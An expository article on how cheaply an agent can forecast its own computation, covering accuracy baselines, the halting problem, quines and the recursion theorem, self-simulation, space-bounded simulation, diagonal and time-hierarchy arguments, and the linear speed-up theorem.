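# Self-prediction by bounded agents: forecasting one's own thinking at a fraction of its cost

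## What it means to forecast one's own thinking cheaply

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own later computation, such as what it will conclude, what it will do or how long it will need. The agent can be a person, a computer program or an abstract machine in a proof. People do this all the time. Someone starting a crossword has a fair idea of whether she will finish it, and someone who promises to think about an invitation often already knows he will decline. Work on the subject comes from computability theory, decision theory and the philosophy of free will, and more recently from experiments on neural networks.

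An agent mostly benefits from forecasting its own answer when the forecast takes much less computation than the answer itself, since otherwise it could simply work out the answer. The question is therefore how accurate the forecast can be for a given amount of computation. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions, and each answer takes 1,000,000 steps of deliberation, meaning the full computation by which the agent reaches its answer. Before it starts on a question, it may use 10,000 steps to forecast its answer.

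The target is what the agent forecasts, here a single yes or no. The compute ratio is the computation spent on the forecast divided by the computation spent on the thinking it forecasts, here 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 1%. The forecast is correct if it matches the answer the agent goes on to give, whether or not that answer is true, so an agent with poor judgement can still predict itself well.

### Accuracy and its baseline

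Suppose the agent forecasts 90% of its answers correctly at this price. That sounds good until one learns that 90% of its answers are yes. A rule that always outputs "yes" is then also right 90% of the time, and it costs nothing. This is the baseline accuracy, the accuracy that an agent reaches by always naming the most common outcome. What matters is how much of the remaining gap a forecast closes:

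(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

At 95% accuracy, the agent has closed half of the gap. At 88%, the figure is negative because the agent, after 10,000 steps, is less accurate than a rule that takes no steps.

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the nineteenth century. Stormscale's *Finley's Tornado Predictions* reports that the meteorologist J. P. Finley claimed accuracies of 95 to 98% for his tornado forecasts. He gave himself full credit for every correct "no tornado", and at a given place "no tornado" is right well over 90% of the time. Finley did have some skill, but his reported accuracy gave almost no idea of how much. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page on forecast verification, puts the improvement over random chance at 36%. This is the Heidke skill score, which has the same form as the fraction above but uses the accuracy of random guessing as its baseline.

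Beating the baseline's accuracy is the right first test for a yes-or-no forecast, but it is coarse and can also miss skill. Suppose an agent will answer yes to 900 of 1,000 questions and no to the other 100. It forecasts "no" 100 times, and half of those forecasts are correct. It then gets 50 noes and 850 yeses right, for an accuracy of 90%, the same as always forecasting "yes". But when it forecasts "no", the chance of a no is 50%, compared with 10% across all the questions. If an unexpected no would cause serious problems, the agent may want that warning even though it doesn't improve accuracy.

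### What there is to forecast

A specific machine makes it easier to explain what a step is and what else the agent might forecast. The standard one is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936–37. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, it has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. Each rule specifies, for one state and one scanned symbol, which symbol the machine writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next. A step is one application of a rule. The definition doesn't limit the length of the tape or how long the machine may run.

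A Turing machine's complete configuration consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the internal state, which together determine everything the machine does later. The most demanding target an agent could choose to forecast is its own complete state at the end of deliberation. It might also want to forecast its reasoning trace, which is the sequence of states along the way or, for an agent that reasons in words, the text of its reasoning.

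In the running example, both targets are usually out of reach because the forecast would take too long to write down. A machine that writes one symbol per step can write at most 10,000 symbols in 10,000 steps, while a million steps of deliberation may change up to a million squares. The exception is a state with a short description. The encyclopedia's first example is a two-state machine that writes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. After a million steps, its tape holds a million alternating symbols, the head is on the next blank square and the machine is back in its first state. That sentence is a complete forecast, made without running the machine, but few deliberations are this regular.

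The final answer is a far smaller target, a single bit in the running example. A forecast of it is coarse-grained, meaning that it summarizes the computation and leaves out most of the detail. If the agent's deliberation ends in a probability, the forecast needs a score that measures distance, since a forecast of 0.70 for a belief that turns out to be 0.72 is strictly wrong but good enough for nearly every purpose. If deliberations vary in length, the agent may also want to forecast its running time, either as a number or as a yes or no to whether it will take more than a million steps. Each target has its own baseline, so 90% accuracy can be much harder to reach on one target than on another.

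### Why running oneself is not a shortcut

The most direct way to find out what a machine will do is to simulate it, reproducing its computation step by step from a description of the machine and its input. Turing showed that one machine can simulate any other. His universal machine keeps the rules of the machine it imitates on one part of its tape and that machine's successive configurations on another. To imitate each step, it finds the rule that fits the latest configuration, marks the symbols involved, and copies out the whole next configuration with the rule's change made.

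An agent could forecast its thinking perfectly by running a description of itself on a universal machine, but the forecast would take far more steps than the thinking, since the machine needs many steps to imitate each one. Modern computers have much less overhead, but no simulator that reproduces every step can use fewer steps than the original. If a deliberation takes a million steps and the agent can use only 10,000 to forecast it, even a simulator with no overhead covers just the first 1%, and the agent has to guess the rest. An agent whose first impressions usually survive reflection can still learn a lot from that 1%. The simulation supplies only the first impression, though, and the forecast relies on the agent's tendency to stick with it.

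Faster hardware can produce a forecast sooner, but it does not reduce the computation the forecast takes. Seth Lloyd's *A Turing test for free will* (2013) describes a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than the brain itself runs and announces the decision before the person has made it. The computer still goes through all the steps of the decision. Lloyd notes that simulating only the decision-making process may take considerably less computation than simulating the whole organism. Deliberation, the denominator of the cost ratio, therefore has to mean only the computation that produces the answer, excluding whatever else the agent is running. Otherwise, a forecast could use 1% of the computation a brain does in a minute and still use more than the decision it forecasts.

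### Time, memory and earlier work

Besides the steps it takes when making a forecast, an agent can also draw on memory and on work it did in advance.

The extreme case is a table of stored answers. If each question is a string of 30 bits, there are about 1.07 billion possible questions. An agent that had already deliberated on all of them could store the answers in about 134 megabytes and then "forecast" any answer perfectly in a few dozen steps. Filling the table would have taken about 10^15 steps. For questions of 300 bits, the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A perfect forecaster that runs in very few steps is therefore possible for any finite set of questions, given enough memory and earlier computation, but most interesting sets would require more of these than anyone can supply.

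Realistic predictors learn from a sample of past cases and generalise. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 practice deliberations, of a million steps each, solely to train a predictor. It has then used a billion steps before the first forecast, not counting the training computation. Spread over 10,000 later forecasts, the practice adds 100,000 steps to each, so a forecast takes 11% as many steps as a deliberation instead of 1%. Spread over a million forecasts, it adds only 1,000 steps to each, and the ratio is 1.1%. If the agent had to answer those 1,000 questions anyway, collecting the examples adds no deliberation steps.

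Whether to count the resources used to build the predictor depends on what one wants to know. An agent facing a decision now can ignore them because they are already spent. For a designer deciding whether a predictor is worth building, they are the main consideration. The cost ratio covers only the use of the predictor, so the resources for building it are a separate figure. A claim that self-prediction takes few resources is incomplete without that figure, much as an accuracy is incomplete without a baseline.

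### The agent inside its own world

The discussion so far would also apply to an agent predicting some other machine. The literature on embedded agency examines what changes when the predictor is part of what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his mind, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is made of the same parts as the rest of it and is smaller than it is.

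*Embedded World-Models*, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why an agent can't model itself in full detail. The agent, Emmy, is part of her environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment would include a fully detailed model of Emmy. That self-model would have to be as big as Emmy herself, and she needs her memory for other things too. The paper summarizes this as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The limit applies to a detailed model of the whole agent. A program can contain a complete copy of its own text, using a construction called a quine, without containing a record of everything in its working memory.

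An agent arguably doesn't need a full model of itself to predict its own thinking. A person rehearsing tomorrow's conversation imagines roughly what someone like her would say, without simulating her own neurons, and is often close enough. A machine might likewise use a simplified model of itself.

Demski and Garrabrant's argument doesn't rule this out. MIRI's page describes an agent that is smaller than its world and knows the world's true physics and starting conditions, but can infer the consequences only very approximately. Such an agent has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation that is fully specified but has not been run. The agent in the running example may be in the same position. It might have its own complete, correct program and still not know what the program will output a million steps later. Standard probability theory is awkward to apply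 here because an ideal Bayesian reasoner (one who revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule) already knows all the consequences of its beliefs. The reply is right that an approximate self-model is possible, but the agent's size doesn't determine how accurate one can be with 1% of the computation, and that question is still open.

### Impossible in general, hard in practice

The best-known limit on predicting computations is the halting problem. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. This result is much weaker than the claim that machines cannot predict themselves, which people often cite it to support.

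The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a real agent has a fixed amount. It is therefore a finite-state machine, meaning that it has a finite number of possible overall states. If nothing from outside disturbs it, such a machine must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever, so one can find out which by waiting. But a memory of a million on-off switches has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so waiting is of no practical use to the agent, even though the theorem no longer applies to it.

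A deadline also removes the impossibility. The agent in the running example always answers after a million steps, so anyone can compute its answer by running those steps. There is still a limit on speed. Lloyd proves that any general method for predicting what time-limited deciders will decide must sometimes take longer than the time limit. This result covers the worst case over all possible inputs, and does not show how long prediction typically takes on the inputs an agent actually meets. Lloyd writes in his introduction that predicting our decisions takes "on average" at least as much effort as making them, but his proof does not show this.

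*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) gives a procedure for predicting whether a program halts on a common version of the Turing machine, whose tape has a left end. The procedure runs a program with n states for at most n steps and checks whether it halts or its head falls off the end of the tape before any state repeats. As n grows, the share of all n-state programs that this procedure settles approaches 100%. This works because the head of a random program moves left and right at random as long as the program keeps entering new states, and such a walk almost surely goes off the end eventually.

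Since Hamkins and Miasnikov count a fall from the tape as not halting, a rule that always outputs "does not halt" also approaches 100% accuracy without running anything, though only their procedure identifies which cases it has settled. If a fall counts as halting, a rule that always outputs "halts" approaches 100% instead. The argument fails for a tape that is endless in both directions, and they leave open whether the result holds there. They prove a much weaker result for every version, that about 13.5% of programs contain no instruction that leads to the halt state and so can easily be seen never to halt. How informative a result about "almost all cases" is depends on the collection of cases, and this collection consists of random tables of rules, which nobody's deliberation resembles.

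Evidence from programs that people write on purpose is more useful. In an editorial in Communications of the ACM, Moshe Vardi discusses Terminator, a tool that proves that programs will finish. The tool's method can itself fail to finish, as the theory implies, but it handles many real programs and has found subtle errors in Microsoft software. Vardi thinks this is because most real programs stop for fairly simple reasons, since programmers almost never think of deep ones. Whether an agent's own thinking also stops for simple reasons depends on the agent, and a theorem about all programs can't settle it.

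A question can also be very hard to answer even when no theorem rules out an answer. Vardi's exception, the Collatz problem, is an example. A program of a few lines starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. When Vardi wrote, nobody had proved whether the program stops for every starting number, though the halting theorem doesn't say that this question is unanswerable. An agent whose deliberation contained a similar problem could not assume that it could forecast its own thinking with little computation just because no theorem forbade it.

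## How much of itself an agent can store

An agent must store a description of itself in memory before it can forecast its thinking by simulation. Simple counting gives a limit on how much of its own state it can record, but a copy of its program usually fits easily.

### Counting states

If a machine has 10 bits of memory and uses 4 of them to record its own state, the whole memory has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, but the record has only 2^4 = 16. The other six bits can take any of 64 settings, so 64 states of the whole machine share each record. If all 1,024 states are equally likely, the best guess from the record is right one time in 64, or about 1.6%. A cleverer encoding doesn't help, because it only changes which states share a record.

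If a machine with n bits of memory keeps a k-bit record of its own state, an average of 2^(n−k) states share each record. The record is complete only when k equals n, and then it takes up the whole memory.

The argument assumes that the machine can reach all of its states. Suppose the four bits hold a counter from 0 to 15, and the other six always hold values calculated from the counter. Then only 16 states occur, and the counter alone identifies each one. A large memory can also be in a state with a short description, like the alternating tape in the previous section. But fewer than one in 1,000 n-bit states can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the state itself, because there are too few short descriptions. An agent can therefore compress a record of its state only if its thinking keeps it in the rare states that have short descriptions.

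The counting argument doesn't rule out storing part of the agent's present state, a prediction about one answer, or a complete record of a past state. One bit can record whether the agent will answer yes, however large its memory is. The 10-bit machine could copy its whole state to a separate 10-bit store, and the copy would remain a full record of that moment. But the machine and the store together form a 20-bit system, which contains no full record of its own present state.

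Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, reached a similar conclusion for physical systems in general. He showed that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change, so an agent can't escape the limit by using randomness or quantum hardware. The result doesn't rule out telling some present states apart, or working out later what state the system was in.

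### A program that contains its own text

A program is usually much smaller than the state of the machine that runs it, and it can stay the same while the state changes at every step. If an agent with a million bits of memory runs a 10,000-bit program, a copy of the program takes up 1% of the memory.

There seems to be an obstacle, which is that a program containing a copy of its own text would need a copy inside the copy, and so on forever. A quine, a program that outputs its own text, avoids this by storing only part of its text and using that part twice. The same trick works in English:

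Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Someone who follows this instruction writes the quoted words twice, first without quotation marks and then with them, which reproduces the original line in full. The quotation contains only the instruction, not the whole line, so there is no endless series of copies.

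In a programming language, the stored text likewise serves once as instructions and once as data, which roughly doubles the length of the program. After the program has reconstructed its own text, it can use that text like any other, for example by measuring its length or running it on a simulator.

Kleene's second recursion theorem, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, guarantees that this works for every task a program can do. Give every program a number, and take any computation Q(x, y) that uses an input x and a program's number y. The theorem states that there is a program, with some number e, whose result on every input x is Q(x, e). So whatever a program can do with the number of some other program, there is a program that does it with its own number. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, gives a short proof:

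1. Given a program with two inputs, one can build a fixed first input into it and get a program with one input. A mechanical procedure finds the new program's number.
2. For any number t, let S(t) be the number of the program that takes x and runs program t on the pair (t, x). By step 1, a program can compute S(t).
3. Some program therefore takes the pair (t, x) and computes Q(x, S(t)). Call its number k.
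4. Now take the program whose number is S(k). Given x, it runs program k on the pair (k, x), which yields Q(x, S(k)). So e = S(k).

Step 4 uses the quine's trick again by giving program k its own number as an input, just as the English instruction comes with a quotation of itself.

The theorem gives a program access to its own text, but not to the results of running that text. If Q(x, y) is "run program y on x and output the result", the construction produces a program that starts by running a copy of itself. The copy does the same, and so on. Like a quine, the program avoids storing an endless series of copies, but it still has to run through such a series, so it never outputs anything.

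Stopping the copy after 10,000 steps ends the series but isn't very informative, because the copy spends those steps starting a copy of its own. A more useful design puts forecasting and deliberation in separate routines, so that the forecaster simulates only the deliberation. This works as long as the deliberation doesn't use the forecast.

### Where the description comes from

A quine contains its own text because someone wrote it that way. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, by Calude, Campbell and colleagues, discusses two ways a system might get a description of itself, which John von Neumann distinguished while studying machines that reproduce themselves. In the "passive" case, someone outside the system supplies the description. A finite system can store this description as one of its parts and use it to simulate itself. In the "active" case, the system has to obtain the description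 by inspecting itself, which in general it can't do.

Calude and colleagues give two reasons. The first is computational complementarity: with some machines, a test that reveals one fact about the machine's state also changes that state, so a second test can no longer reveal another fact about the original state. The second is that no procedure can find the rule behind every pattern of behaviour. Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many rules, which may give different predictions of what comes next.

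Both reasons apply to an agent that has to learn about itself by experiment. A program that can read its own file doesn't need to infer its rules, although someone else put the file there. People have no such file and have to rely on what they remember of their past behaviour. These memories can be enough for a good forecast even if they don't reveal the rules that produced the behaviour.

### A computer that simulates its own world

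Wolpert uses the recursion theorem to show that a computer could simulate the entire universe it belongs to, including itself. His universe consists of a computer and a finite environment, and it changes in discrete steps. His main assumptions are that some program can calculate the universe's state at any later step from its initial state, that the computer can run any program on data it reads from its environment, and that the computer's memory can grow by any finite amount whenever needed. He doesn't claim that our own universe meets these conditions.

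Giving a universal machine its own description and some input w isn't enough for it to predict its own behavior, because it would compute what it does when its input is w alone, and its actual input is the description plus w. Adding another description to account for this changes the input again, and Wolpert points out that the machine would need an infinitely long input.

The recursion theorem gets around this. The universe's state at a given step, say step 1,000, depends on the initial environment and the program that the computer starts with, which take the places of x and y in the theorem. There is therefore a program that reads the initial environment and computes the state the universe has at step 1,000 if the computer starts with that same program. When the computer runs this program, it eventually halts with a complete description of the universe at step 1,000, including the computer.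 The same program works for every initial environment, but a different step generally needs a different program. Wolpert also shows that an algorithm can find the program for any given step.

The computer always finishes after the moment it is simulating. If it finished simulating step 1,000 by step 1,000, its memory at that step would hold a description of the environment and of that same memory. Wolpert assumes an encoding in which the pair takes more room than the memory's contents alone, so the memory would have to be longer than itself. The only exception is an environment with one possible state, because there is nothing to record about it.

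This delay also explains why the computer doesn't need to complete an infinite series of simulations. The simulated computer is always at an earlier step than the real one. When the real computer reaches step 1,000, both are still working on their simulations, so the real one only has to reproduce the simulated one's unfinished work.

In one of Wolpert's examples, a computer starts by copying the initial environment onto its tape, finishing at time t1. It then adds its own internal state at t1 and the state of the environment at t1, which it calculates from the initial one, finishing at t2. The tape now holds a complete record of the universe at t1, which consisted of the tape's contents, the computer's internal state and the environment. The computer then does the same for t2, finishing at t3, and so on. Each record is out of date by the time it is complete, and the tape gets longer with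 every round.

He also describes ways to meet his definition by "cheating". A computer could stay blank until the chosen moment and then copy the state of the environment. Cutting the computer off from its environment early would prevent this, but even an isolated computer could count until the chosen moment and do all the calculation afterwards.

This kind of self-simulation is useless as a forecast, because the complete state for step 1,000 only becomes available after step 1,000. Its cost ratio is above 1, but Wolpert leaves open how far above, and how quickly a computer could produce an approximate simulation. His proof of the delay concerns the complete state, so it doesn't show that a forecast of a single yes or no must also come late. Self-simulation also depends on the assumption that memory can grow, because an agent whose memory is fixed and already full has no room for a description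 of all its contents, let alone of its environment.

### Halting on a fixed memory

Running a program with fixed memory until it stops or repeats a state will, in principle, show whether it halts. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2^n states, so if it is still running after 2^n steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop.

For the 10-bit machine, this takes at most 1,024 steps. For a machine with 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, it can take about 2 × 10^90 steps. At a billion steps per second, that is more than 10^73 years. According to Calude and colleagues, physical limits on time and energy make computations of more than 10^30 steps infeasible. A 100-bit machine can exceed that number.

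The check also needs memory that the machine doesn't have. A counter that goes up to 2^n takes about n bits, as many as the machine itself. Another method runs two copies of the machine, one twice as fast as the other, and checks whether they are ever in the same state after the start. This finds short loops much sooner, but the two copies take 2n bits. An agent could use either method on a routine that occupies a small part of its memory, but not on a computation that fills the whole memory, because that leaves no room for the counter or the second copy.

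### Simulating a long computation in little memory

An agent may also have too little spare memory to rerun a deliberation by copying every step, since a million steps can write on up to a million squares of tape. For 50 years, the best general method used memory proportional to t / log t to simulate a computation of t steps. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that memory proportional to √(t log t) is enough. Ignoring constant factors, simulating a million steps takes about 50,000 squares under the old bound and about 4,500 under the new one.

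Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. A machine's head can move at most b squares in b steps, so each block depends only on a few short stretches of tape and on the machine's state at the end of the previous block. Each stretch was last used during an earlier block. The result of the final block therefore depends on a few earlier blocks, each of which depends on a few others, back to the start. These dependencies form a tree about t/b levels deep, with the final block at its root.

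Williams evaluates the tree with a procedure that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024, which reuses the same working space at every level. The obvious method keeps a result of about b symbols at every level, which adds up to about t symbols and saves no space. The Cook and Mertz procedure needs about b squares of working space, plus about (t/b) × log b squares to keep track of its place in the tree. Longer blocks increase the first amount but reduce the second. The total is smallest at a block length of around √(t log t), which gives the bound in the theorem.

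The simulation uses less memory but takes far more time. It recalculates earlier blocks repeatedly because it doesn't store their results. Cook and Mertz's procedure also has to evaluate an algebraic extension of each block's function, and the number of steps in a single evaluation grows exponentially with b. When b is about 4,500, that number has more than 1,300 digits, again ignoring constants, while the original computation took only a million steps. Williams leaves open whether a simulation could save memory without adding so much time.

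The theorem is compatible with the counting argument because the simulation never holds the machine's complete state. It only has to recover the last block, which contains the answer. In principle, an agent with a few thousand free squares could work out the answer to a deliberation that fills a million squares, but deliberating would be far quicker. The theorem covers Turing machines with several tapes, but Williams doesn't know how to extend it to machines that can jump to any memory address, as ordinary computers do, unless one can calculate in advance which addresses the machine will use.

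The theorem also implies that, on a machine with several tapes, deciding whether a program halts within k squares of memory takes at least roughly k² steps in the worst case. Waiting for a repeat can take exponentially many steps, but nobody has proved that every general method needs anywhere near that many.

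## Why no general method outruns the thinking it predicts

An agent that lacks the resources to simulate itself can't rely on a general forecasting method instead, because no method can take any program and any question and find the program's answer faster than the program does. The proof is a diagonal argument, which takes a proposed predictor and constructs a program that runs the predictor and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Turing used a diagonal argument to show that no procedure solves the halting problem. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, used one for computations with a time limit, and Lloyd applies both versions to decisions.

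### Deciders without a deadline

Lloyd calls anything that answers yes-or-no questions a decider and treats it as a Turing machine. Each decider has a number d, and each question has a number k. Given question k, decider d outputs 1 for yes, outputs 0 for no, or runs forever. Let f(d, k) be the decider's answer, or F, for "fail", if it runs forever. A perfect predictor is a program that computes f.

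The values of f form an endless table, with a row for each decider and a column for each question. One corner of it might look like this, with an extra row at the bottom:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d = 2 | 0 | **F** | 1 | 1 |
| d = 3 | 1 | 1 | **0** | F |
| d = 4 | F | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row contains a new function, g(k) = NOT f(k, k), which is 0 where the diagonal has 1, and 1 where the diagonal has 0 or F. So g differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and from every other decider on the question that shares its number.

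Now suppose that some program computes f:

1. Another program can then compute g. Given k, it runs the program for f on the pair (k, k) and reverses the result.
2. This second program answers yes-or-no questions, so it is a decider and has a row in the table. Call its number m.
3. On question m, decider m outputs g(m), so f(m, m) = g(m).
4. By the definition of g, g(m) = NOT f(m, m).

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no program computes f.

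Decider m runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) describes the same construction in terms of an agent who reacts to a prediction about herself by falsifying it. A real agent might do this when shown a forecast, but the proof only requires that such a program exist somewhere in the table.

Lloyd points out that the argument also covers deciders that guess at random or run on quantum computers, so chance doesn't remove the limit. There is also no general way to find out in advance which decisions are predictable. Even a predictor that is allowed to make mistakes must fail on some questions, either by giving a wrong answer or by reporting that it has none. But failure rates can keep falling as predictors improve, so the theorem doesn't imply that failures are common.

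### Deciders with a deadline

The halting argument doesn't apply to agents with a deadline, like the one in the running example. Lloyd gives each decider a limit of T steps, which can depend on the lengths of d and k, and treats a failure to answer by then as a no. A program can now compute f by running the decider until the deadline. It remains to show that no program can always compute f within T steps.

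Suppose a correct predictor finished within T steps on every pair. The program for g, which runs this predictor on (k, k) and reverses the result, would then also finish within T steps. It would be one of the time-limited deciders, with some number m, and the same contradiction would follow: f(m, m) = g(m) = NOT f(m, m). Every correct predictor must therefore take more than T steps on some pairs.

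g takes slightly longer than f, although Lloyd treats it as obvious that it doesn't. Reversing the answer takes no extra steps, because one can swap yes and no in the predictor's final rules. But the program for g receives one copy of k and has to make a second, which takes a few steps per symbol. Strictly, then, the argument excludes only predictors that finish early enough to leave time for the copying. If k is 10,000 bits long, copying it might take 20,000 steps, or 2% of a million steps.

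A general predictor at a cost ratio of 1% is therefore impossible. It would need only 10,000 steps for any decider with a million-step limit. Decider m could copy its number, run the predictor on itself and reverse the result in about 30,000 steps, then wait until the deadline to answer. The forecast would take 1% as many steps as the full deliberation, and it would be wrong. Most of that deliberation would be waiting, though, and the part that produced the answer would take longer than the forecast because it included the forecast.

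Hartmanis and Stearns originally studied how fast a machine can print an endless sequence of binary digits. A program can list all the sequences that machines can print within a given time limit. Another machine can work out the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, printing the opposite of each. Its sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so no machine can print it within the limit. They also showed that, with minor restrictions, a limit U allows more sequences than a limit T if U grows faster than T².

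The time hierarchy theorem implies, for example, that a machine can solve some problems in at most n⁵ steps on inputs of length n, but no machine can solve them in time proportional to n². Fortnow and Santhanam (2007), in *Time Hierarchies*, summarize the proof method as letting the machine with more time simulate the machines with less and then negate their answers. The original theorem required squaring the time limit, but later work reduced this to multiplying it by a factor that grows like its logarithm.

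### What follows for a particular decider

Lloyd draws four conclusions:

- (a) No general technique can determine whether a decider will reach a decision at all.
- (b) Any general technique for finding out what time-limited deciders will decide must sometimes take longer than the decider itself.
- (c) A decider that can run any program can't answer every question about its own future behaviour.
- (d) If such a decider has a time limit, simulating its decision process takes it longer than going through the process.

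Conclusions (a) and (b), the two results above, are about a single method that has to work for every decider. They are consistent with some deciders being easy to predict, such as one that always says no.

Conclusion (c) does apply to individual deciders, because predicting a decider that will run any program means predicting all those programs. The limit is weaker when there is a deadline. If the decider takes 50 steps to imitate one step of another program, the diagonal argument rules out only forecasters that are right on every question and take less than about a 50th of the decider's own time. The limit would apply to a person who agreed to work through any program by hand, but few people do that.

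Conclusion (d) is true if simulating means reproducing every step one at a time, since that can't take fewer steps than the original process. But Lloyd then claims that a decider can't know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process. This doesn't follow, because there may be another way to find out the decision.

For example, suppose a decider multiplies two 1,000-digit numbers by the method taught in school and answers whether the product is even. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about a million steps. A forecaster can get the same answer in a few steps by looking at the two final digits. This forecast is always right, while always guessing "even" is right 75% of the time for random numbers. We could exclude this example by assuming that a sensible decider would look at the final digits itself, but the claim would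 then only hold for deciders that already use the fastest method, and most agents can't know whether they do.

Lloyd gives a more ordinary counterexample in an extract from his 2006 book *Programming the Universe*. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife knew all along what he would order because she remembered his earlier lunches, so she didn't need to simulate his thinking. He remembered them too, so he could have made the same forecast before opening the menu.

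By the standards of the first section, her forecast showed no skill, because always guessing his most common order would also have been right every time. But it was accurate and took almost no computation, which refutes the claim that knowing a decision in advance requires simulating it. Lloyd notes that other people may predict a choice that the person making it can't. His theorem is consistent with his wife's success, since she only had to predict one man's lunch order.

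In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) turn the claim about simulation into a conjecture. They imagine a cook named John whose breakfast depends on his thoughts and memories that morning. A machine built around his apartment scans it the night before, and a computer locked in a safe uses the scan to work out what he will make. They argue that what matters for John's free will is whether the computer's calculation has to contain some counterpart of his thoughts, not whether it finishes before or after breakfast.

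Krumm and Müller conjecture that any universal machine can reproduce the outputs of most other machines only by some form of step-by-step simulation. The universal machines in standard textbooks work this way, but Krumm and Müller couldn't determine whether all of them must. A proof would cover only "most" machines, so it might not apply to a particular agent. The multiplying decider is an exception, and a person with regular habits could be another.

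### A limit on the fastest computations

Calude and colleagues prove a different limit on speed. For any output that a universal machine can produce, at least one input produces it in the fewest steps. If the machine could reproduce every computation, including its own, in fewer steps than the original, it could produce this output in fewer steps than the minimum, which is impossible. A universal predictor therefore cannot predict some of its own computations any faster than it runs them.

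This result is of little use for forecasts of a single yes or no. The minimum is taken over every input that leads to the output, including one that simply contains the answer. A program that prints "yes" takes a few steps, even if the deliberation that led to "yes" took a million. The theorem rules out only forecasts that take fewer steps than that program, so it doesn't rule out one that takes 10,000. The agent's difficulty is finding out whether to print "yes" or "no", which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem is more informative about long outputs that no program can produce quickly.

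Calude and colleagues also show that short programs can take extremely long to finish. As n grows, the largest number that a program of at most n bits can output eventually exceeds any computable function of n, and some short programs run for a comparably large number of steps before they stop. A predictor therefore can't calculate from a program's length how long it might have to wait. The group concludes that algorithmic prediction would be impossible even in a deterministic universe with computable laws, but their proof supports only the weaker conclusion that no predictor can be faster than the original in every case.

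### Predicting others and predicting oneself

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he thinks the time hierarchy theorem matters little for free will, because one agent, Alice, can still predict another, Bob, if she has slightly more computing power than he does. For example, if Bob's program takes n² steps, a general program can simulate it in n^2.0001 steps, for large n and ignoring constant factors. The theorem only rules out general simulation in significantly less than n² steps, and this example shows that it is close to the best possible result.

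Aaronson adds that Bob's free will seems more at risk if Alice can predict him than if he can predict himself. He therefore looks for physical obstacles that would keep Alice from getting the information she needs about Bob, and sets computational obstacles aside.

Needing slightly more computing power does matter for self-prediction. Alice can buy a faster computer, but if Bob's forecast takes a little longer than his decision, he will have decided before it is ready. Bob needs a method that takes less computation than the decision, but it only has to work for him.

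Aaronson also gives an example of how easy people can be to predict. Years earlier, he had written a program that guessed a user's next key press as they pressed G and H in any order. It only checked which key had usually followed the same last few presses before. It was regularly right about 70% of the time, because people are bad at producing random sequences. If users pressed both keys equally often, always guessing the same key would have been right 50% of the time, so the program closed 40% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Counting a few past key presses takes far less computation than simulating a brain.

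### Is a forecast at 1% of the cost possible?

The diagonal argument rules out a single method that can forecast every decider's choice in 1% of the steps the decider takes. An agent that needs to predict only itself can use a predictor designed for its own program. Whether a predictor that fast exists for every program depends partly on what counts as a step.

A larger alphabet lets a Turing machine do any computation in fewer steps. Hartmanis and Stearns prove that the number of steps can be halved. Their new machine stores each pair of the old machine's symbols as a single symbol on one square. It also keeps two nearby old symbols in its internal memory, so it always has access to the symbol that the old machine would be reading and the symbols on either side. These three symbols and the old machine's internal state determine the old machine's next two steps, so the new machine can carry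 out both at once.

Repeating the construction halves the number of steps each time, a result known as the linear speed-up theorem. Seven rounds reduce a million steps to about 7,800, less than 1%. If the deliberation starts with a question on the tape, the new machine first has to pack the question into its larger symbols, so a speed-up this large requires a deliberation much longer than the question. When that condition holds, every decider that runs on a Turing machine has a perfect predictor that takes less than 1% as many steps.

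The new machine takes fewer steps because it does more in each one. After seven rounds, each square holds 128 of the old symbols. If the old machine used two symbols, the new one needs 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, and its table needs at least one rule for each. All the world's computers together couldn't store such a table. The new machine still goes through the whole deliberation, 128 steps at a time, much as if the old one were running on faster hardware.

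The speed-up theorem strengthens the bound on general predictors. If a general predictor took at most 100 times the deciders' time limit, a larger alphabet could bring it below that limit, which the diagonal argument rules out. So, provided that the time limit grows faster than the length of the input, a general predictor must sometimes take more than 100 times the limit, and the same holds for any other fixed multiple. This is possible because the deciders include machines with alphabets of every size, and a predictor with a fixed alphabet may need very many steps to imitate one step of a machine with a much larger alphabet.

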